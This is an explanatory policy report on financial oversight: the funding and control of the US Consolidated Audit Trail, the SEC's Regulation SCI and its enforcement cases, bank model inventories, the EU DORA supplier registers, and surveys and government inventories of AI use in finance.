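The exchanges and FINRA own the trail jointly, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. Four companies own most of the exchanges and so hold 21 of the 27 votes, according to a 2025 letter from FINRA to the SEC. Brokers can advise the committee but have no vote. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, complained in 2023 that the committee could ignore brokers' advice and had done so.

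Citadel proposed requiring a two-thirds majority for every funding decision. That alone would change little, because the four companies could reach the required 18 of 27 votes without anyone else. Citadel also proposed giving each group of exchanges one vote, which would matter more because the four companies would then have four votes out of ten. The SEC could not give brokers a vote under the current arrangement, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on committees of this kind.

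Brokers nevertheless pay most of the cost. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit set aside the SEC's approval of an earlier fee model, in a case ASA had brought. The court objected that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers and had relied on an outdated cost analysis. The exchanges and FINRA submitted a revised model that September. In *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2025), the brokers' association SIFMA urged the SEC to reject the revised model, and Citadel Securities (2025) argued that it exceeded the SEC's authority.

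The SEC modified the funding model and approved it on 16 March 2026, in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). The buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee on a trade, and the exchanges and FINRA pay the remaining third. An exchange may not create a new charge that passes its third directly to its members. If the fees exactly covered the 2026 budget, brokers would pay $104 million and the exchanges and FINRA $52 million. ASA and others returned to the same court eight days after the approval.

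In *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026), SIFMA puts the brokers' share of the costs at 80 percent or more, not two thirds. It may be including costs that the exchanges and FINRA pass on to brokers through other charges. Its main argument is that the SEC has no incentive to keep the trail small, because the SEC benefits most from the trail and effectively controls it but pays nothing. It also argues that the exchanges have no incentive to listen to the firms that do pay. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames these flaws for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns".

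The fall in the budget gives SIFMA's argument some support. After the court ruled and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief", the SEC and the exchanges found ways to save $92 million in a year. But some of those savings came from collecting and keeping less data, so they do not show how much of the earlier spending was waste.

SIFMA wanted the SEC to pay for the trail from the budget Congress gives it, and then to run it directly. Trading firms had argued along similar lines in FIA PTG's *Making the Case for Congressional Oversight Over CAT Funding* (2023), when the trail cost more than $15 million a month. They wanted a capped budget and government audits.

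### The SEC's plan to take over

Atkins adopted much of this after comments on the concept release closed on 22 June 2026. In *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, Roland (2026) reported in August that the SEC had received hundreds of comments and would rescind the 2012 rule.

On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Brokers and exchanges would report directly to the SEC or an organisation it appoints, and Congress would fund the system. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, says the plan would save more than $100 million a year. That figure more likely refers to earlier reforms, since a further cut of that size would leave barely a third of the 2026 budget.

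Many of the trail's critics and defenders agree that it should be funded through Congress. Legis1 reports that FINRA, Citadel, SIFMA and the exchange companies Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX all supported this when the SEC asked for views in April. SIFMA welcomed the SEC's proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). So did ASA, whose chief executive called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". His support is a little surprising, because the plan would give the data to the agency whose leaked files had worried his group in July.

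Better Markets also wants the SEC to run the trail, but worries about its funding. The SEC acknowledges in the proposal that uncertainty over its budget could disrupt funding, and that the trail may have to compete with the agency's other programmes if Congress provides too little. User fees would offset the appropriation, so taxpayers would still not pay for the trail, but Congress would decide each year how much the SEC could spend.

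The trail could lose about two thirds of its income if the SEC has not secured money from Congress by the spring of 2028. Under the fee model approved in March, the exchanges and FINRA may not bill brokers for the trail after 31 March 2028. Comments on the new proposal are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will adopt a final rule.

The proposal would leave the contents of the reports substantially unchanged. The SEC is still considering other reporting changes but has chosen to settle control and funding first, so the trail is unlikely to include algorithm identifiers or futures soon.

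## Regulation SCI and the systems behind exchanges and clearing houses

The Consolidated Audit Trail records what happens to orders. The SEC uses a separate rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), to find out whether the computers handling those orders work properly. The rule requires exchanges, clearing houses and a few other organisations to keep their systems reliable, report failures to the SEC and describe major changes. A clearing house makes sure that the buyer in a trade gets the shares and the seller gets the money. The rule also covers the audit trail's own database.

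For more than two decades before the rule, this kind of oversight was voluntary. Under policy statements from 1989 and 1991, SEC staff inspected exchanges' systems and asked exchanges to report significant failures and changes. But the SEC could not make exchanges follow its recommendations, according to *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), the release adopting the rule. Congress's audit office had urged the SEC to make the programme compulsory ten years before the rule. In many cases, exchanges had not fully disclosed their problems, according to the SEC's proposal to extend the rule, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023).

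The SEC acted after several failures, including the Flash Crash. In 2012, a software bug disrupted the exchange operator BATS's own initial public offering, and a fault at Nasdaq delayed the first trades in Facebook. The rule took effect in February 2015, and exchanges had until that November to comply.

### Which organisations and systems count

In 2023 Regulation SCI covered 47 organisations: 24 exchanges, nine registered clearing agencies and three exempt from registration, seven alternative trading systems, two processors that combine the exchanges' price data, FINRA, and the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes rules for municipal bond dealers. An alternative trading system is a private venue, usually run by a broker, that matches buyers and sellers much as an exchange does. The rule covers only the larger ones, such as those that handle at least 1 percent of the dollar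 value traded in listed shares.

Regulation SCI applies to a covered organisation's systems if they directly support trading, clearing and settlement, order routing, market data, market regulation or surveillance. This includes systems that a supplier runs on the organisation's behalf, so renting servers doesn't exempt an exchange. Other systems are covered only for security purposes, and only if an intruder could use them to reach the main ones. An exchange's office e-mail, for example, can fall outside the rule if it is properly separated from the trading network.

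Some systems are "critical" because the market has few or no substitutes for them. They include the systems that open and close trading on a stock's main exchange and those that halt trading. After a wide-scale disruption, an organisation must plan to restore its critical systems within two hours and resume trading by the next business day.

None of these tests depends on how a system works. The rule covers a program that looks for market manipulation at an exchange whether or not it uses machine learning. The SEC therefore doesn't have to decide what AI is, but it also doesn't learn from the rule which systems use AI.

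### Disruptions, intrusions and compliance issues

The eCFR's *Regulation SCI*, the government's online text of the rule, defines three kinds of event that organisations must report. A systems disruption is a fault that stops a system working normally or makes it work significantly worse. A systems intrusion is any unauthorised entry into a system. A systems compliance issue arises when a system breaks securities law or the organisation's own rules, even if it is running smoothly. For example, an exchange would have a compliance issue if its software filled orders in a different sequence from the one set out in its rulebook.

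Reports of compliance issues come closest to showing the SEC what an automated system decided. An exchange can make these reports because it has to write down how it matches orders, so its staff can compare what the software did with what it should have done. A trading firm has no public rulebook for its strategies. If its algorithm sells too fast, as the one in the Flash Crash arguably did, nobody outside the firm can identify a rule it broke.

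### One outage and its deadlines

On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) failed to hold its usual opening auctions in many stocks. An opening auction sets a single price for the orders that have built up before trading starts. Without the auctions, some stock prices swung wildly in the first minutes, and the SEC cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of erroneous prices in hundreds of stocks. NYSE blamed a manual error in the configuration of its disaster-recovery system.

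Because openings depend on a critical system, NYSE had to inform all its members as well as the SEC. Its reports to the SEC are confidential, but the deadlines are not. If NYSE had closed its investigation on 10 February, its timetable would have looked like this:

| Deadline | What the SEC receives |
|---|---|
| 24 January, immediately | A first notice, by phone or in writing |
| 25 January | A written description of the event and the systems affected, with whatever the exchange knows about the effect on the market |
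| Until the investigation closes | Updates when the exchange learns something new or the SEC asks |
| 17 February | A final report, with an estimate of how many parties lost money and how much |

If the investigation had taken more than 30 days, NYSE would have had to file an interim report by 23 February and a final report within five business days of finishing the investigation.

The reporting clock starts when a responsible senior manager, or someone the manager has designated, has a reasonable basis to conclude that there has been an event, not when the fault occurs. The 97 e-mails that Knight Capital's staff ignored would not have started it. To help prevent warnings from being missed in this way, the rule requires organisations to monitor their systems and to have procedures for alerting the right managers quickly, but faults that an organisation doesn't notice still go unreported.

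Reporting rules are lighter for events with little or no effect. The organisation lists minor disruptions and intrusions in a quarterly summary to the SEC. It must keep records of minor compliance issues but doesn't have to include them in the summary, so the SEC may never learn about a program that breaks an exchange's rules in small ways unless SEC inspectors look through those records.

### Planned changes and the yearly review

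Every quarter, each organisation sends the SEC a report on material changes to its systems. A report due at the end of April covers changes made since January, those under way and those planned up to the end of September. If an exchange decides on a change in May and makes it in June, the SEC may first read about it in July. The old voluntary programme asked for 30 days' notice, so it would have given staff more warning in such cases if the exchange cooperated.

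Each organisation also writes its own criteria for which changes are material. German trading firms had similar freedom in tagging their algorithms, and they did it in very different ways. Exchanges are fewer and the SEC knows them better, but an exchange may still report a long list of changes only because it has a low threshold for what counts as material.

Qualified and objective reviewers must assess the risks to an organisation's systems and test its controls once a year. At least every three years, testers must also try to break into its networks. The review report goes to senior management within 30 days and to the SEC and the board within another 60, so it may be three months old when the SEC receives it.

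None of these filings has to include a complete list of the organisation's systems. In 2023, eight years after the rule took effect, the SEC proposed requiring a written inventory, observing that "not all SCI entities maintain such a list". An exchange without a list may overlook a system that the rule covers, and the SEC has no list to check the exchange's reports against.

### What the reports cost

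To estimate paperwork, the SEC assumes that each of 47 organisations has five reportable events a year, not counting minor ones, for a total of 235. A count of actual reports is hard to find.

The SEC estimates that a first notice by phone costs $512 in staff time, the 24-hour report $8,863 and the final report $13,672. An event that needs no updates therefore costs about $23,000 and takes 60 hours of work. With the few updates the SEC expects, five events a year would cost an organisation about $119,000, and all 47 organisations about $5.6 million. That total is small compared with the audit trail's 2026 budget of $156 million, but it excludes repairs, quarterly reports and the yearly review.

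The review probably costs more than the event reports. The SEC wanted to add 21 organisations to the regulation and estimated that a stricter version of the review would cost them $9.6 million a year in total, or about $457,000 each. It expected their reports on material changes to cost another $3.6 million a year.

### Penalties for poor plans and late notices

The SEC brought its first case under Regulation SCI in March 2018, when NYSE and two sister exchanges paid $14 million to settle several charges. Some of the charges concerned an outage on 8 July 2015, when technical problems stopped trading on NYSE for about three and a half hours, four months before exchanges had to comply with the rule. The charge under the rule was that NYSE and its sister exchange NYSE American lacked reasonable policies for backup and recovery.

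In 2019 the Options Clearing Corporation, which clears all exchange-traded options in the United States, paid $15 million to the SEC and $5 million to the CFTC. The case was mostly about how the corporation managed financial risk, but the SEC also faulted the corporation's policies for protecting its information systems.

In May 2024, Intercontinental Exchange, NYSE's parent company, paid $10 million after the SEC decided that its subsidiaries should have reported an intrusion immediately. Another company had warned Intercontinental Exchange in April 2021 of a possible intrusion through a previously unknown weakness in its remote-access equipment. Intercontinental Exchange's staff found malicious code on one device but did not tell compliance officials at its exchanges and clearing houses for several days. After four days, the company concluded that the event was minor.

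Two of the five SEC commissioners objected that the penalty was out of proportion to a minor event. The harm was slight, as they said, but SEC staff learned of the intrusion only because they contacted the company while looking into similar weaknesses elsewhere. Early notice can help the SEC warn other organisations that use the same equipment, even if the first victim suffers no damage. The 2023 proposal would have required organisations to report all intrusions promptly, without first judging whether they were minor.

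In all three cases, the charges under Regulation SCI concerned policies or notices rather than the failure of a system, because the rule requires reasonable plans, not faultless technology.

### Whether outages became rarer

There seems to be no good count of outages before and after the rule took effect. In 2023 the SEC wrote that it lacked the information to predict how much the rule would reduce the frequency or severity of events. Even a count of reports would be hard to interpret. Exchanges had not disclosed all their failures under the voluntary programme, so reports could have risen after 2015 even if the systems became more reliable.

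The SEC's best evidence that Regulation SCI works comes from March 2020, when trading volumes rose sharply at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the stock exchanges kept working. A senior executive at FINRA gave the rule much of the credit, and a trade magazine agreed. They may be right, since the rule requires organisations to plan for extra capacity and test their systems under stress. But exchanges also earn money from heavy trading, so they had their own reasons to prepare for it.

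The SEC cited NYSE's January 2023 failure as evidence of how much harm interruptions can do. It is an awkward example for a proposal to extend the rule, because NYSE had already been subject to it for more than seven years. The mistake also involved the disaster-recovery system, which the rule requires exchanges to have. In June 2024 a fault at a price-data processor covered by the rule led to trading halts in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99 percent of their value.

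These failures show that a supervisor can receive every report on time and still be unable to prevent the next outage. The rule may have helped even so, since exchanges might have had more failures, or taken longer to recover, without it.

### The failure at CME

On the night of 27 November 2025, the cooling system failed at a data centre near Chicago owned by another company, CyrusOne, and CME Group, the largest American operator of futures exchanges, had to stop trading for more than ten hours. The halt affected contracts including the E-mini, the future that the large seller sold in the Flash Crash. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because it first expected the interruption to be short.

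If the same fault had stopped a stock exchange, the exchange would have had to notify the SEC immediately. But Regulation SCI covers systems only "with respect to securities", so it doesn't apply to CME's futures systems. The CFTC, which supervises CME, has its own reliability rules for futures exchanges and requires them to report such halts. The SEC had no right to a report under Regulation SCI, even though trouble in E-mini futures had spread to shares within minutes in 2010.

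Different rules can apply within a single company. Two firms that store records of swaps, which are private contracts whose value depends on something else, are registered with both the SEC and the CFTC. The CFTC requires them to report malfunctions and give advance notice of important changes. Its rule doesn't apply to their records of swaps based on individual securities, for which the SEC had only a more general requirement.

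CME's failure also began with a supplier. Regulation SCI holds exchanges responsible for systems that others run for them, but unlike the EU's rules for financial firms, it doesn't require a register of technology suppliers. The 2023 proposal would have required exchanges to oversee their suppliers, including cloud providers (SEC, 2023), and to plan for losing a supplier on which a critical system depended.

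### Why Knight was outside the rule

Knight's router did the kind of work that Regulation SCI covers, but Knight was a broker. The rule applies to brokers only if they run a large enough alternative trading system, and then only to that system. Other SEC and FINRA rules require brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges and to plan for emergencies, but not to tell the SEC immediately when a router fails.

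The March 2023 proposal would have extended Regulation SCI to 17 of the roughly 3,500 registered brokers, the two swap record-keepers, and two foreign clearing agencies, Euroclear and Clearstream. A broker would have been covered if it held at least 5 percent of all brokers' assets, or handled at least 10 percent of the dollar value traded in any of listed shares, listed options, Treasury bonds or federal agency bonds. Five brokers held about half of all brokers' assets.

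The SEC argued that a failure at such a firm could harm the whole market, but the firm would bear only part of the cost. Customers also can't see how much a broker invests in reliable systems, so they can't easily reward the careful ones. Some investors depend on a single broker and would struggle to trade if it failed. These are good reasons to supervise the largest brokers, though they don't show how many failures the rule would prevent.

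Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, so it might only just have qualified. If the rule had applied, Knight would have had to test changes before using them and have controls over how staff installed them. Those requirements might have caught the faulty installation, but a report to the SEC would probably have come too late to help.

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew 14 proposals made under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, according to Marcus, Tropp and colleagues (2025) in *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*. They included the changes to Regulation SCI, as Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* confirms, and a plan to make investment advisers and funds report cyber incidents. The SEC said it "does not intend to issue final rules" on any of the 14, BenefitsPRO (2025) reported, and would have to issue new proposals if it decided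 to pursue them later.

Nothing had replaced the proposal by mid-July 2026. The text of Regulation SCI in the eCFR still did not cover ordinary brokers, however large, and did not require an inventory of systems.

### Decisions that produce no fault

If the SEC had extended Regulation SCI to brokers, it would have learned more about whether their systems worked, but not much more about how their algorithms decided what to trade. The same limit already applies to exchanges. Suppose an exchange trains a model to flag suspicious trading for its investigators. The model is a surveillance system under the rule, so the exchange must report a serious outage. But if the model gradually starts missing one kind of spoofing, it may keep running normally for months before anyone notices a problem to report.

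The exchange would have to mention the model in a quarterly report if it considered the installation a material change, but it might not count retraining as one. The rule also doesn't require the exchange to record why the model flagged one trader and ignored another. A yearly reviewer could find the weakness by testing the model on old cases of manipulation, but only if the reviewer thought to check the quality of the model's decisions as well as the security and reliability of the computers running it.

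## Banks' registers of models and technology suppliers

Since 2011, American bank supervisors have asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, from the formula that scores a loan application to the program that looks for money laundering. This inventory is close to a list of a bank's own systems. Regulation SCI doesn't require exchanges to keep such a list. Since January 2025, the EU has also required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

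Model inventories include many traditional statistical models and may leave out a chatbot, while the supplier register covers technology services whether or not they contain AI. Neither is an inventory of AI deployments, but both come closer to one than Europe's trading notifications do.

### What a bank records about a model

The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued their guidance on models in April 2011. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. Under the text that the FDIC (2024) published, a bank should make someone responsible for a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. An entry for a fraud model might look like this, with invented details:

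| What the bank should record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Spots card payments that may be fraudulent |
| Use and restrictions | All personal cards, but not business cards |
| Inputs and their sources, including other models | Payment records, and a customer risk score from model 212 |
| Outputs and their intended use | A score from 0 to 100; the bank blocks payments above 90 |
| Whether the model is working properly | Yes, but it misses more fraud than last year |
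| Last update | 3 March |
| Exceptions to the bank's policy | None |
| People responsible | The developer and the validator, by name |
| Validation | Done in January, due again next January |

Validation is a check that a model performs as the bank expects. The entry helps answer three of a supervisor's five questions, because it covers the model's use, its condition and some of what it depends on. If model 212 fails, the bank can see from the entry that its fraud checks may fail too. But the bank judges the model's condition itself, and the entry may be months out of date.

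Such lists tend to have gaps, as Knight Capital's description of its trading controls did. The 2011 guidance addressed this by making a bank's internal auditors responsible for assessing whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

The American agencies also had a practical rule for what counts as one model. Any variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry, cross-referenced to the others. A bank that adapts a credit model for three countries has three entries if each version needs separate validation, and one if a single validation covers them all. This rule is easier to apply than Germany's decision paths, but it gives banks a reason to decide that one validation is enough, since every extra entry means more work.

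Britain's equivalent is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. According to JD Supra's summary, the inventory should be comprehensive and help the firm identify how its models depend on one another. Firms also sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and check the top tiers most thoroughly.

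In both countries, the inventory stays with the bank until a supervisor asks for it. A supervisor who wants to know how many banks use a particular company's credit model has to ask each bank, then combine their differently formatted lists.

### The American revision of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three American agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter and looser text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes maintaining a model inventory as "common industry practice", whereas the 2011 text said a bank "should" maintain one. It omits the earlier detailed list of contents, and an effective inventory now needs only enough information for the bank to understand its model risks. The description of an inventory no longer mentions retired models, although Knight's accident involved a retired function.

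The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but the harm may already have happened by then.

The new text explains more clearly how to grade models. A model's materiality depends on its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and on its purpose. Models that a bank uses to manage its financial risks, for example, rank higher. The bank considers materiality together with inherent risk, which is higher for models that are more complex, rest on more assumptions or use weaker data. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than identify it and monitor whether it becomes material.

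The same model can therefore have a high grade at one bank and a low grade at another, which is a good reason to list deployments rather than products. Grading this way also avoids the mistake of grading by complexity alone, which would have put Citigroup's selling program near the bottom.

But the definition of a model leaves out a lot of automation. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes software that simply follows fixed rules, so it would probably have excluded Knight's router.

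The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and AI agents, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". One reasonable argument for treating them separately is that bank validators often compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, which they can't do with a chatbot's answer to a customer. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The agencies announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

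Generative AI made up 56 percent of the AI systems that British financial firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). If American banks have a similar mix, the guidance on inventories leaves out more than half of their AI systems, because it excludes generative AI. A bank may list these systems anyway, but an examiner can't assume that it has.

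RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) reports that British supervisors have kept their principles independent of technology. A bank therefore can't leave a model out of its inventory just because it is generative. This seems the better choice for an inventory, even if the agencies are right that generative systems need different tests, because a bank can list a system before anyone has worked out how to validate it.

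### The EU's linked tables

DORA requires banks, insurers, investment firms, exchanges and most other financial firms to each keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Firms send their registers to national supervisors, who pass them to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, as Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* explains. Unlike model inventories, these registers go to supervisors every year in a standard format.

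The register is a set of tables that share codes. In simplified form, the main ones are:

| Table | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Entity | Which company in the group uses the service |
| Function | What the company uses it for, such as payments, and whether that function is critical or important |
| Contract | The agreement under which the company gets the service |
| Supplier | Who provides the service, and the supplier's parent company |
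| Subcontractor | Who the supplier relies on, and how far down the chain |

The contract's reference number appears in several tables, so a supervisor can trace a bank's payments function to the contract, then to the supplier and the supplier's own suppliers. The Consolidated Audit Trail links reports of an order similarly. Supplier codes also work across firms, so a supervisor can combine many banks' registers and search for the same company.

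### How combined registers reveal a shared dependence

Suppose four banks file the following rows. The banks, suppliers and numbers are invented.

| Bank | Assets | Function | Direct supplier | Subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €300 billion | Fraud checks | P | Cloud K |
| B | €100 billion | Loan decisions | Q | Cloud K |
| C | €100 billion | Payments | R | Cloud K |
| D | €500 billion | Payments | Cloud M | None |

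Bank A knows that it relies on P and that P relies on Cloud K. It cannot know that Q and R also rely on Cloud K, because those suppliers are in other banks' contracts. A supervisor who sorts the rows by subcontractor can see that a failure at Cloud K could stop work at three of the four banks at once. If the supervisor looked only at direct suppliers, it would see four different suppliers and no reason for concern.

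How risky each cloud supplier looks depends on the measure. Cloud K supports 75 percent of the banks and Cloud M only 25 percent, but each supports banks with half of the total assets. Firms also record how hard it would be to replace a supplier of an important service. If Bank D could leave Cloud M within a week and the other banks would need a year to leave Cloud K, Cloud K is the bigger danger.

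Small omissions can also change the result considerably. Firms have to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. If Bank B decides that loan decisions are neither critical nor important, its last cell is empty, and Cloud K appears to support two banks that together hold 40 percent of the assets. If Bank A also forgets to fill in its last cell, Cloud K appears to support only one bank, with 10 percent.

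AI is harder to find in the register than cloud services. Suppose P, Q and R all use the same language model from a developer, L. If the banks list L as a subcontractor, a supervisor can see that P, Q and R share a supplier. But the register's standard list of service types has no entry for AI, so L would probably appear under software or cloud services. The supervisor would not learn which model L supplies, or whether an overnight update to it changes the loan decisions at Bank B.

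A bank can also download a model that its developer has published and run it on the bank's own machines. The bank may then have no contract with the developer and nothing to enter in its register. Ten banks could build their fraud checks on the same free model and share its weaknesses, and their combined registers would show no connection between them.

### The trial run and the critical suppliers

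The EU authorities tested the register in 2024 with 1,039 volunteer firms across all member states (EBA, 2024). They analysed almost 1,000 registers, of which 6.5 percent passed all 116 data-quality checks (ESMA, 2024). Half of the others failed fewer than five checks.

The authorities had asked only for firms' best efforts, and the results were in line with what they expected. Linklaters notes that 86 percent of the errors were missing mandatory information. Missing information is easier to detect than a wrong answer, because a computer can find an empty cell but not a subcontractor the bank doesn't know about. Blank cells can still hide a shared supplier, as with Cloud K.

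Official reporting began in 2025, and national supervisors had until 30 April to pass the first registers to the European Supervisory Authorities, which planned to apply the requirements more strictly than in the trial. The European authorities then used the registers as the starting point for choosing the suppliers that matter most to the whole financial system (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). This suggests the data had become usable, but it doesn't show how many smaller or more distant suppliers were missing.

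On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the law's four criteria: how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

The 19 designated providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. AI developers are not a separate category, although Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud computing.

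Britain has a similar regime with a shorter list of suppliers. The Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and the regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Financial firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures.

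A register of suppliers could also have helped American supervisors before CME's trading halt in November 2025, though it would not have prevented the failure. It would have recorded that the exchange depended on a CyrusOne data centre, and supervisors could have searched the register for other firms in the same building.

### What supervisors learn only by asking

Supervisors still depend on surveys for the most basic facts about AI in finance. Britain has one of the longest series. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), written with the FCA and published on 26 October, is the fourth since 2019. It draws on 196 firms, of which 105 answered the full set of questions. The main results, as DIGIT and Wraight report them, were:

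| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI systems that come from third parties | not reported | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warn against comparing the years too directly, because different firms answered and the questions changed. The last row shows that in 2024 firms were about as likely to use outside suppliers for their most important AI systems as for the rest. By 2026, more than half of the most important systems came from outside suppliers.

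The share of systems that firms rated as high-materiality fell from 16 percent in 2024 to about 7 percent, but the number of such systems rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. Ten firms reported 43 percent of all systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer. If one of those top ten started counting every version of a tool separately, the national totals could change noticeably, a problem that Germany's algorithm tags also had.

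The firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. While 77 percent reported deep knowledge of their own systems, only 24 percent reported it for third-party ones. To oversee third-party systems, 81 percent relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms, and 54 percent said they had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models. An inventory entry for such a model may be complete and still contain little more than what the supplier told the bank.

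Many firms do not regularly check even the systems they understand. DIGIT reports that 94 percent of firms that answered the full survey had a firm-wide policy or standards for AI, but only about half had ongoing monitoring, and about half did periodic reviews. Firms without these checks would have trouble telling a supervisor whether their systems were working properly.

Four in five firms in the same group had deployed agents, mostly to support people's decisions, and 46 percent had agents that could act within set rules. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. These figures are useful for deciding how urgently to write rules for agents, which the American guidance on models leaves out.

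*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Burges Salmon, 2026) notes that the survey was voluntary. The survey's 196 firms are a small fraction of those the FCA regulates. Firms that had something to hide, or didn't know what they were running, had little reason to take part. Those that did take part assessed themselves, and each decided what counted as deep knowledge or high materiality. The last few surveys were two years apart, so the regulators could miss the whole early spread of a new technology.

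In the survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the provider relationships that firms reported. This total does not show how many firms would stop working if all three failed, because a firm may use several providers and depend heavily on none. To estimate that, regulators would need to know which functions run on which provider, as the EU's register records.

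Other countries have similar gaps. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The board judged that authorities were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Dependence on third parties was among the hardest things to monitor, along with similar behaviour across markets and the quality of firms' control over their models. The board blamed limited data and a lack of transparency, among other causes.

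The Financial Stability Board (2025) offered authorities a range of direct and proxy indicators. A direct indicator measures AI use itself, such as the number of AI systems a bank runs. A proxy measures something likely to accompany that use, such as spending on computing power. Proxies are cheaper to collect and firms may already report them, but they can't show whether two banks rely on the same model. For AI suppliers, the board looked at how critical each one is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a customer could switch. The EU used similar criteria a month later to choose its critical suppliers.

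In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI was connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. Of the firms it surveyed, 40 percent already rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected to do so within one to three years.

European supervisors could trace more of these connections by joining the two kinds of list. If each bank's model inventory listed the DORA contract number for every model the bank had bought, a supervisor who heard that supplier Q had failed could ask banks which models came under Q's contracts, and learn within hours that one of them was the model Bank B uses for loan decisions. Banks would have to add one column to an inventory they already keep, and use another code for models they downloaded free, since those have no contract.

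## Government AI inventories and China's algorithm filings

Banks keep their model inventories private, so outsiders rarely learn how complete they are. Several governments publish lists of the AI systems their agencies use. Auditors and journalists have compared some of these lists with what the agencies were running and found many systems missing. The lists mostly cover government offices rather than power stations, but they are the closest thing to a public register of AI deployments.

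### The American inventory

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a December 2020 executive order. Congress put the requirement into law through 2027 with the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the instructions for the lists and has set no end date, according to *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a May 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

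Each entry describes a "use case", a specific purpose for which an agency designs, buys or uses AI. This is close to a deployment, but agencies also have to list pilots and uses they ended within the past year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), they report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt, as are research and national security uses. GAO's *AI Implementation* notes that the 2020 order also exempted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

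US federal agencies listed 710 AI uses in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The latest inventory, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. The agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105 percent since 2024. Brookings reports 69 percent because it uses a higher 2024 total.

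Some of the growth is real. Generative AI uses at the 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. But an agency's reported total can be a poor measure of its AI use. NASA reported 390 uses in fiscal year 2022 and 425 in 2025, yet FedScoop calculated that the 2025 figure was a rise of about 2,260 percent, which implies that NASA had listed only about 18 uses in its previous inventory.

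NASA's staff probably changed what they counted, rather than giving up nearly all the agency's AI and then taking it up again. They may have done so because so much of NASA's work is research, which is exempt. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the overall growth came from new uses, better reporting "and also NASA".

### Unclear definitions

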